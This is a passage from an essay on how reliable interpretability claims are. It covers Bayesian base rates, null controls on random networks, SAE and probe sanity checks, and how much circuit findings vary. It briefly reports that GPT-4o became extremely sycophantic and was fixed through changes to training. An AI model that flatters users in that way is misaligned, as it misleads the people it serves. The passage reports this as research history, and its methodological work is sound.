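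Counting revisions can also mislead because many of them may concern the same claim. Saatsi takes this point from the philosopher Marc Lange, who imagines a company board with ten seats and 240 changes of membership in ten years. A new member might expect to be out within weeks, but perhaps nine people have stayed throughout while one seat kept changing hands. The claim that SAE features can steer a model is like that one seat. Several teams have revised it or revised each other's revisions, but only one claim is in doubt. Saatsi replies that Lange's point doesn't defend realism against Laudan, who concluded only that success is an unreliable test of truth. I think that's right, but the point still matters for estimating how often claims fail, since the number of revisions can exceed the number of claims revised.

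Another objection is that the historical lists of discarded theories leave out too much. In her encyclopedia entry *Pessimistic Induction* (2012), Roush notes that the theory of bodily fluids was accepted for centuries, but its success was hardly comparable to that of germ theory, since it offered little more than herbs and bloodletting against the plague. Physicists believed that an ether filled space, but some philosophers argue that it played no crucial role in the calculations behind their successful predictions. On this view, the parts of the theory that the predictions depended on were sound. The reply is that the physicists didn't know which part their predictions could do without, and we may not know this about our own theories.

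The modular addition case is similar, because the formula for the network's output didn't depend on the step that later researchers replaced. Marking the whole paper as "failed" or "held" would hide this. But a reader in 2023 could not easily have told which part would be replaced. The complaint is therefore a reason to judge each part of a paper separately, but not to discount the record.

### Going claim by claim

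In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher, recommends that the field's critics proceed "claim by claim" instead of dismissing whole areas. Some sceptics think neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts answers that they are deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists aren't discouraged from studying. Others say the research has led to no improvements, and Potts answers with examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for examining an image classifier to find a better one. The discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, later helped researchers design better state space models, a different type of language model.

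Potts also reminds critics that many people once mocked neural networks, and that number theory seemed useless before modern encryption. This argument has the same weakness as Laudan's list, because he names obscure fields that later mattered but none that stayed obscure.

Potts concedes most on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, no one used an analysis of circuits or activations to detect the problem early or help fix it. In August 2025 Potts wrote that he still had no safety success story.

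So Potts and the critics disagree mainly about whether the research is worthwhile, and neither the improvements nor the disappointments show whether a given finding is true. An account of induction heads could inspire a better model and still be partly wrong, just as the caloric theory was useful but wrong. Potts's advice to judge each claim separately is sound. But a reader who took it to mean that only a paper's own experiments count would have accepted nearly every claim that later needed revision, because those papers had experiments too.

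### One sum with two inputs

A judgement from similar past cases is often called the outside view, and a judgement from the details of the present case the inside view. A builder who adds up the stages of a kitchen renovation and promises six weeks is taking the inside view. A customer who has noticed that his last ten kitchens took twelve weeks is taking the outside view. They look like rivals, and people do argue as though one had to choose. Bayes' rule, the basic rule of probability for changing a belief in the light of evidence, uses both:

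odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The outside view supplies the odds before the evidence, and the inside view supplies the likelihood ratio. Odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x / (1 + x), so odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. In Magnus and Callender's example, the odds of illness before the test are 1 to 999, and a positive result is 20 times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one. The positive result is good evidence of illness, but it raises the odds only to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%.

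Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this reasoning to medical research. By a finding he meant a statistically significant relationship, such as a link between a gene and a disease. His formula needs three quantities. R is the number of true relationships for each false one among those that a field tests. The power, 1 − β, is the chance that a study detects a relationship that exists. The significance level α, usually 0.05, is the chance that a study reports one that doesn't. The share of positive findings that are true is then

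PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

where PPV stands for positive predictive value. With 80% power and as many true relationships as false ones, 94% of positive findings are true. With one true relationship for every ten false ones, the share drops to 62%. When geneticists test 100,000 gene variants and only ten matter, it is about 0.1% at 60% power, although a positive result has raised the chance twelvefold.

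Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that the odds that a hypothesis is true after a positive study follow from Bayes' rule. They are the prior odds, R, multiplied by (1 − β)/α, which is 16 at the usual power (1 − β) of 0.8 and significance threshold (α) of 0.05. A hypothesis with prior odds worse than 1 to 16 is therefore still more likely false than true after a positive study.

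Ioannidis then added bias, u, the share of analyses that shouldn't have produced a finding but are reported as one because of choices in design, analysis or presentation. If u is only 0.1, the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 5.7. As the errors due to chance shrink towards zero, PPV levels off at R / (R + u), so more data can't remove this bias.

For interpretability, bias in this broad sense matters more than chance. Researchers can run a model on 100,000 sentences, so the measured effect is seldom a fluke. The problem is usually that the effect is real but the interpretation is wrong. Three of Ioannidis's warnings also fit the field closely. Findings are less likely to be true where researchers search through many candidates, and an SAE can provide millions. The same is true where methods are unsettled and researchers report only their best results, and his 2005 example of this was artificial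 intelligence. Findings are also less likely to be true in fashionable fields. If ten teams ask the same question and it counts as answered once any of them gets a positive result, the 94% in the example above falls to 71%.

Ioannidis's formula can't prove the claim in his title. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but found the proof partly circular, because the model lets any single study, or even a pooled analysis of many, provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied under the same title that he had never claimed that no study could be convincing, and that the probability of a finding being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in his examples. Readers of interpretability papers can use the formula to see how its inputs combine, but nobody has measured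 R (the pre-study odds that a claim is true) or u (bias) for the field.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed that replication makes a finding more likely to be true. Two independent positive studies with a likelihood ratio of 16 each have a combined ratio of 256, enough to raise a hypothesis's probability from 1% to about 72%. The paper also cites a survey in which only six of 166 links between genes and diseases replicated consistently. Multiplying the ratios is valid when errors are due to chance. If both studies share a flaw, the second adds much less evidence, so it matters which flaws a replication could expose.

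### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A reader finds 100 past claims of the same kind as a new one. Thirty held up, and the other 70 failed in one of three ways. In 25 cases, the method gave the same result on a network with random weights. Another 25 did not hold on new prompts. In the last 20, the effect was real, but a different component caused it.

Researchers now put the new claim through three checks, one for each kind of fault. The random-network check catches 90% of claims with the first fault, the check on new prompts catches 80% of those with the second, and the check for other components catches 75% of those with the third. A claim with one of these faults always passes the other two checks. Each check passes a true claim with probability 0.95, since true claims sometimes fail by chance. The table follows the 100 past claims through the same checks.

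| Past claims | At the start | Passed random-network check | Also passed new prompts | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held up | 30 | 28.5 | 27.1 | 25.7 |
| Same result on a random network | 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Broke on new prompts | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Another component did the work | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Total remaining | 100 | 76 | 54.6 | 38.2 |
| Share that held up | 30% | 37.5% | 49.6% | 67.3% |

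So the reader should start at 30%, then move to about 50% after the first two checks and about 67% after all three. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, with starting odds of 30 to 70 and likelihood ratios of 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1.

After passing two checks that catch 80% and 90% of their targets, the claim is still only about as likely to be true as false, because nobody has tested for the third fault. That fault, in which another component did the work, accounts for 20 of the 27.5 false claims that remain. Even perfect versions of the first two checks would leave those 20 beside at most 30 true claims, so belief could not rise above 60%. A second random-network test, as good as the first but with fresh random weights, would raise belief only from 49.6% to 50.5%. The check for other components is the weakest of the three, but at this stage it is worth far more than any refinement of the others.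 If the researchers had run it first, it would have raised belief only from 30% to 34%, because claims with the other two faults would have remained.

Failing a check should change belief in a claim more than passing one. If a claim fails the random-network check, the probability that it is true drops from 30% to about 6%. After a claim passes the first two checks, failing the third lowers the probability from 50% to about 8%. This assumes that true claims rarely fail a check, so it wouldn't hold for a check they often fail.

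### What should move belief

Passing a check should raise belief in a claim only to the extent that false claims would fail it. Lipton makes the same point about inference in general, that evidence is weak support for a hypothesis if it would have been the same had the hypothesis been false. The difficulty of the check and the precision of its result don't matter in themselves. Stander and colleagues' interventions did little to confirm the coset account, because a network that didn't fit it passed them too. Counting experiments can therefore mislead badly. In the invented example, no number of passes on tests like the random-network check can raise belief above 40%, because such tests can't remove the 45 claims with other faults. A reader who multiplied the odds by 1.4 for each pass would wrongly move from 30% to 70% after five passes.

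The record also shouldn't lower belief a second time for a failure mode that researchers have already tested. A quarter of such claims turn out to be artefacts that also appear in random networks, but this is no reason to cut the 67% to 50%. The starting odds already included that quarter, and the check has since removed most of it, so only about 7% of claims that pass all three checks have that fault. The example does properly use the record for two different purposes. The number of past failures sets the starting odds, and their causes determine how many false claims would get past each check. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, similarly finds that how far success supports a scientific theory depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories have been.

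The base rate already accounts for evidence that every published claim has. A new SAE feature usually comes with a sensible label and a few striking passages of text, but so did the features in the failed claims, or nobody would have published them. A reader who doubles her odds because of the label moves from 30% to 46% without justification. The label should raise her odds only to the extent that it is better than the labels in earlier claims, for instance if it predicts the feature's activity on new text unusually well.

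If every new paper includes a random-network test, passing it no longer sets a claim apart. The reader can start from all 100 past claims and count the pass as evidence, or start from the 76 that would have passed and ignore it. Both methods give 37.5%. Starting from the 76 and also counting the pass gives 46%, which is too high because it counts the same evidence twice.

### Where the calculation is weak

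All the inputs to this calculation are guesses. The ten retested claims in the earlier table had a failure rate of 30% or 80%, depending on what counts as failure, which gives a starting belief of 70% or 20%. The same three checks, with the same mix of faults, raise these to 92% and 55%. If the check for other components caught 40% of its targets instead of 75%, the final figure would be 57% instead of 67%. Some decisions can tolerate this much uncertainty. Pauker notes that a doctor may reasonably treat a serious illness when the treatment has only modest risks, even if the chance that it is right is well under half. A researcher deciding whether to spend a week following up a finding is in a similar position, but a company that wants to rely on the finding to certify a model is not.

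The example also assumes that each false claim has one fault and that the checks are independent, but real checks often share material. The team that found a circuit may draw its new prompts from the same template as the old ones. The check might then catch 30% of the fragile claims instead of 80%, and belief after all three checks would be 51%. When the same people choose the layer, the prompts and the measure of success for every check, one bad choice can let a false claim pass all of them. A check by another team with its own prompts therefore deserves more weight, even if it is no better designed.

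Unknown failure modes do the most to lower the probability that a new claim is true. The 30 claims that "held up" are those in which nobody has found a fault. Suppose ten of them are false in a way that no one has thought to look for, and so pass every check. The probability that the new claim is true after all three checks is then 43%, not 67%. Even checks that caught every known kind of fault would raise it only to 67%. Such an oversight is plausible, because researchers who judged SAE features before 2024 had little reason to test for absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of the job of a general one.

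The philosopher Kyle Stanford bases a version of the pessimistic induction on this kind of ignorance. Past scientists failed to think of the theories that later replaced theirs, and he sees no reason to think we are different. Roush replies that scientists now have methods that rule out large classes of alternatives without anyone having to think of each one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' accuracy proofs come close to doing this, because a wrong explanation tends to weaken the guarantee whatever its fault, but so far they cover only small networks on mathematical tasks. For a language model, a reader has to leave some probability for faults nobody has thought of, and she can't calculate how much.

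Finally, the sum treats a claim as true or false, but half of the ten retested claims were narrowed. The best remedy is to split a paper's claim into parts before doing the sum. "Removing these heads lowers the score on these prompts" and "these heads carry out the task in three steps" may rest on the same experiments, but they belong to different reference classes. Confirming the first takes little more than a successful rerun of the code, while the second can fail in any of the ways listed in the table.

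## Does the method also find something in a random network?

One check in the invented example repeated the researchers' method on a network with random weights. This is a null control, in which researchers run the same analysis on a system they know lacks what they are looking for. In the best-known case, neuroscientists in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time picked out parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs.

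The error was statistical. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. If researchers run 10,000 tests, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, they should expect about ten false alarms. The usual remedy is a multiple-comparison correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a harder version of this problem, because many of its methods produce large effects on random networks, and no such correction removes those effects.

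### How to run the control

1. Choose the null system. The usual choice is a network with the same design as the real one and random weights.
2. Run the whole analysis on it, including every choice that the researchers made by looking at results. If they reported the best of 30 layers for the real network, they must also take the best of 30 for the random one.
3. Repeat this with many random networks, since each gives a slightly different score.
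4. Compare the real score with the random scores, for both significance and size.

A simple formula gives the significance:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test can take little compute.

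The size of the effect is the real score minus the average random score. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate, guessing is 50% accurate, and probes on random networks average 78%. The probe beats guessing by 30 points, but training the network contributed only 2 of them. If the random networks all score very close to 78%, those 2 points will be highly statistically significant, so the p-value alone would not show how little the network had learned.

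### Saliency maps

AI researchers first gave this idea much attention in work on saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two controls on several methods for making these maps. In one, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and measured how much each map changed. In the other, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Those networks did no better than guessing on new images, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

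Some methods passed, including the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's score. Its maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that gives cleaner pictures, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Hendrycks and Hiscott summarize this episode by saying that the maps barely changed, but that is true of only some of the methods.

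Two further methods produced visually misleading maps. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers, a person could still make out the bird in the map, although the map's positive and negative values no longer had any relation to the original ones. These methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible in the map. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced similar pictures.

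Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the tests' results depended partly on the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network's map may highlight it, as a trained network's should, and two matching maps could both be right. They built tasks in which the right map would differ between the two networks. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group, in this case the espresso. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

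Yona and Greenfeld compared the maps by eye, the practice that Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but their main point holds. A method can fail a null control because the task doesn't distinguish a good explanation from a trivial one. They also noted that the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed their revised tests, so the tests no longer gave a reason to prefer either.

### Random labels for probes

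A probe can also succeed by memorising, without relying on what the network has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a control that keeps the network and randomises the labels. For a part-of-speech probe, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag that stayed the same at every occurrence, so "bank" might always be tagged as an adjective. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

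Popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks did, and were more selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective, so judging by accuracy alone may have favored the wrong layer.

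The control has its own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it has only one tag in the control task, and the best strategy is to memorise the tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe scored 74% on the random tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. That assumption fails here because activations identify the word, and the word determines the tag.

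High selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats as a sign that a network encodes a property, supports that conclusion only if the control blocks the shortcut that matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) designs its control around one such shortcut. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. To make the controls, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

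### What a random BERT contains

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* begins by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaging the activations for each sentence. Several patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A multiple-comparison correction would remove the correlations, as it would have removed the apparent brain activity in the dead salmon's fMRI scan.

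The probe results are harder to dismiss. In a larger experiment, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 sentences at every layer of the real BERT and of 100 random copies. The real network beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. The test could not distinguish it from the random copies at any layer, though its lead over them was larger in the later layers. A probe can work on a random network because the network keeps enough information about which words a review contains, and a review that includes "terrible" is probably negative.

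For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers score higher than the random copies. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the embeddings, the activations that represent each token before the first layer, and it remains after passing through random layers. The difference between the network's score and the random one measures what the network adds.

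In a third experiment, they used a small Pythia model to test a published finding that probes can read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and by the last random layer the figure had fallen to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and in the final layers their lead was about 25 times the normal spread among random networks. The lead was therefore real, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

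### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. Some versions kept the trained embeddings, some had every parameter randomised, and some were the original models before training. Another control used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, so the network could not recognise words.

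For each SAE they sampled 100 features. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it, then judged whether marked words in other texts fitted the description. Features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. In the smallest models, features from trained networks scored clearly higher, as Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer network. Features from the control, which used noise in place of embeddings, scored close to chance.

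That last result suggests where the random networks get their features. Each token is fairly rare and has its own direction in the embeddings. Suppose the activations are a sum of a few directions, x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, as an SAE assumes. A random layer that multiplies them by a matrix W produces

Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

which is a sum of the same kind, with the same strengths and new directions. Heap and colleagues also found, in small artificial examples, that random networks can make such structure more pronounced. They leave open which effect matters more in language models. Data of another kind can give another result. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs did much better on a trained chess network than on a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that a useful chess idea, such as a knight fork, may not be a rare item in the input in the way that an unusual word is.

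They then looked for a measure that would distinguish trained networks from random ones. Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if those layers hold more abstract concepts. Stability across seeds might also distinguish the two, given Gerasimov and colleagues' result for a random GPT-2.

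### Trained networks with partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE to test whether training the dictionary adds anything. They compared ordinary SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with three restricted kinds. The first kept its feature directions fixed at random values and learned only when each feature should be active. The second could adjust its directions but had to keep each one close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The third learned its directions but kept the pattern that activates each feature fixed at random.

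The abstract reports similar scores for restricted and ordinary SAEs. The best restricted SAE scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary one. On sparse probing, which tests how well a single feature can identify a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On causal editing, they were 0.73 and 0.72. Causal editing tests whether researchers can, for instance, make the model place Paris in Japan while it still connects Paris with the French language. But each restricted score comes from whichever restricted SAE did best on that test. In these averages, taken over three seeds for one layer of Gemma 2, no single restricted SAE matched the ordinary one on every test.

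| SAE | Variation explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random activation patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across three layers in two models, the ordinary SAE was significantly better than the restricted SAEs in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, although these counts include the weakest restricted SAEs. The abstract's word "matched" is too strong, but "nearly matched" fairly describes the best cases.

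Chanin's audit of the benchmarks, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), explains part of the result. Chanin took a public SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2 and made two damaged versions. The first shuffled the directions so that each feature had another feature's. The second was a wholly random SAE with about as many active features per token as the original.

| Benchmark | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random SAE |
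|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| The same on a larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the directions made no difference to the first three benchmarks, because they depend only on when a feature is active. Two of Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs were free to learn when features should be active, so their good interpretability and probing scores reveal little about whether directions matter. The causal editing result is more troubling, because that benchmark does depend on the directions, and an SAE that could barely change them still did as well as the ordinary one.

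The original SAE beat the random one on all six benchmarks, but the random SAE's 0.744 on probing could easily be mistaken for a modest success if a paper reported it without a comparison. The benchmarks are also noisy. Chanin ran each one five times on the same SAE and calculated that two single runs of one-feature probing must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues' scores of 0.69 and 0.72 differ by 0.03, though they are averages over three seeds.

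Chanin advises against using the last two benchmarks in the table at all to measure SAE quality, even though both cleanly separate the original from the random SAE. Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting a few features stops a probe from relying on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when the task is to identify their profession. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting features damages one probe without damaging related ones. At some settings, both scores fell as the SAE received more training. On artificial data, the usual version of spurious correlation removal also ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones.

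### Circuits and causal models

Causal methods can also give a positive result on a random network. In causal abstraction, researchers propose a simple procedure, such as the three steps of the IOI task, and look for a map from the network's activations to the procedure's variables. They test the map by running the network on two inputs, swapping the activations that the map assigns to one variable, and checking whether the output changes as the procedure predicts. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough map can match any network to any procedure. When they used such maps on randomly initialised language models, which can't do the IOI task, the output matched the procedure's prediction every time.

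When a flexible map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables gets a perfect score on a random network, the score comes from the map, much as a powerful probe can memorise labels. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. They then need a reason to believe that the network stores the variables linearly, and a perfect score can't provide one.

For circuits, a random network is an awkward control because it doesn't perform the task, so there is no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. Shi and colleagues (2024) instead keep the trained network and randomise the circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, they test whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on the circuit, and whether the circuit contains nothing superfluous. To test preservation, they draw many random circuits from the same network and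 check whether the proposed circuit matches the model's behaviour more closely than nearly all of them. To test dependence, they check whether removing the proposed circuit does more damage than removing a random one.

The size of the random circuits matters because a random selection that covers most of the network will also be faithful. A circuit may therefore easily beat small random circuits but not larger ones. Shi and colleagues applied their tests to six published circuits. Those that researchers had built into a model by hand behaved as ideal circuits should, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of control when they made random additions to the IOI circuit.

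### What a match and a difference justify

If a random network scores as well as the trained one, the score can't support a claim about what the network learned, though the claim may still be true. An SAE trained on a random network can have a feature that is active on the word "lion". The label "lion" is accurate because the word entered the network with its own direction, but it would be a mistake to say that training had produced a concept of lions. Heap and colleagues present their own result as a limit of the scores, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

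A match between the results from a trained network and a random one should lower belief in a claim only when the claim, if true, would have produced a visible gap. If BERT worked out a review's sentiment from context, for example, probes on its layers should have beaten probes on random ones. In the invented example, a failed random-network check lowered belief from 30% to about 6% because true claims almost never failed. With automatic description scores, a genuine feature in a large Pythia model would score well, but so would features from its random copies, so a match is about as likely for true claims as for false ones. The reader should ignore the score and stay near 30%.

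Heap and colleagues compared average scores over 100 features per SAE, so a trained network could still have particular features that no random network would have. To test a claimed deception feature, researchers would have to search the random network's dictionary for its best deception feature, with the same data and effort, and compare the two.

A clear difference between the trained and random networks shows that training changed whatever the score measures, but how much this matters depends on the null. The place-name probes beat guessing by a much wider margin than they beat random layers on top of trained embeddings, and only the second comparison isolates what the layers contribute. A badly matched null can also create a difference. Heap and colleagues found that trained networks resembled random networks with the same overall weight scale more than they resembled networks from before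 training, so part of a gap may come from scale alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing among several nulls, including shuffled labels, partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations, and reporting the choice. Several of these need no retraining, which makes them practical for large models.

Its wider proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, to report its uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives. It separates four ways for an explanation to go wrong:

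- The estimate may be unreliable, because it varies with the seed or data, or because nobody corrected for many tests.
- Every explanation of the permitted kind may fit the network badly.
- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
- The researchers may have measured something other than what they claim, as when they report that a concept is readable and conclude that the network computes it.

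Null controls help most with the last of these, and ordinary statistics with the first. Neither can decide between explanations that fit the data equally well. Suppose a small network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Both would beat any control in which the units carried random values. Researchers have to intervene on each unit to find out that the network uses both. If they force A to 0 when the input is 1, the real network still outputs 1 through B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0.

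## Would another competent analyst reach the same finding?

Suppose two analysts study that small network, which copies its input to units A and B. The first removes A without losing the output, finds that she then can't remove B, and reports a circuit containing only B. The second starts with B and reports a circuit containing only A. Neither made a mistake, and their findings differ only because they tested the units in a different order. Finding a circuit in a language model involves many more choices of this kind, some of which are set by the analyst's software.

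### The choices behind a circuit

Researchers usually pair each prompt for the task with a corrupted version, in which they have changed the information the task depends on. They then replace parts of the model's activity and keep the parts whose replacement most reduces performance on the task.

| Choice | Typical options | How it can change the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Different templates or word orders | A head may matter for one sentence pattern and not for another |
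| Corruption | Swap the two names, or use three unrelated names | Only information that differs between the two versions counts as part of the task |
| Ablation | Zero, an average, or the activation from a corrupted prompt | Zero also removes information that every prompt shares |
| Metric | The margin between two names, or the match with the model's whole output | Parts that affect other words count only under the second |
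| Size threshold | Keep ten connections or ten thousand | A larger circuit takes in backup parts |
| Seed | Which prompts the software happens to draw | Connections near the cutoff move in or out |

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared how seven earlier studies had tested circuits and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which had kept 87% of the model's margin in the original test. When they cut individual connections instead of whole heads, which fits the original hypothesis better, the median score rose well above 100%. The score fell when they used activations from single sentences instead of averages, or when they ablated at every word position instead of only those the hypothesis left out.

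Even the order of the arithmetic can change a circuit's score. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives a score of 100%, because both averages are 2.5. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. On the IOI circuit, the second method also gave much higher scores than the first.

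These differences would matter less if one procedure were correct. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny networks that researchers had compiled from a known program, so the right circuit was already known. One network reports, at each position in a string, what share of the characters so far are the letter x. Its attention head needs to know the position, which it receives through a connection from the input. Position 5 is the same in every prompt, so an analyst who replaces that connection's activity with activity from another prompt sees no change and leaves the connection out, while one who sets the activity to zero destroys the position information and has to include the connection. Three circuit-finding programs had earlier failed to recover the "true" circuit, but that circuit assumed zeros while the programs used other prompts. When Miller and colleagues made the two match, all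 three programs recovered it perfectly.

Two analysts who disagree may have asked different questions. One may have asked how the model decides to output a name at all, and the other how it picks the right name. Both can be right if they say which question they asked, but a reader who sees only "the circuit for this task" can't tell which one it answers.

### One task in 15,840 settings

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often such choices would change what an analyst reports. It used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and combined seven methods of scoring connections, seven types of ablation, four kinds of corruption, four metrics, three size thresholds, two versions of the prompts and five seeds. Every option came from published software. Mahale pre-registered the study, publicly fixing the analysis and the criteria for each conclusion before the main run. The plan had 18,480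 settings, but one scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the size rule in 8,279 of those, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

A short program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or spread out. Nine different statements came up. The flip rate is the chance that two settings, drawn at random, give different statements:

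F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of settings, n is the number that give a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose five of ten analysts report "early layers", three "late layers" and two "middle layers". They form 45 pairs. The first group contains 10 pairs that agree, the second 3 and the third 1, so 14 pairs agree and 31 differ, which makes the flip rate 31/45, or 69%. The formula gives the same answer, 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90. With many analysts and nine possible statements, the flip rate can reach at most about 89%, when all nine are equally common.

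Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, spread out", came from 41.1% of the settings. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", contradicts it and came from 28.5%. Fixing the metric for all analysts lowered the flip rate to 59.4%, and fixing any other single choice left it above 70%. Fixing the seed lowered it by only about 0.1 percentage points, so analysts in this study would still have disagreed even if they had all drawn the same prompts.

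Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. It is not surprising that circuits of such different sizes look different. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. This figure is fairer, but it averages very different cases. The table shows some of the sizes, with size still in the statement, next to random circuits with the same number of connections.

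| Connections | Settings | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Overall, discovered circuits of equal size had a lower flip rate than random ones (27.5% against 42.3%), so the methods do pick up something real about the model. But this advantage holds only up to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000, random circuits agree more, because a random draw of 1,000 or more connections touches every component and always yields the same statement, and a draw of 500 usually yields it too. Perfect agreement at 10,000 connections is therefore uninformative. Almost nine in ten of the equal-size pairs have 10 or 10,000 connections, so the 27.5% is mostly a blend of a 45% rate at 10 connections and a rate of zero at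 10,000.

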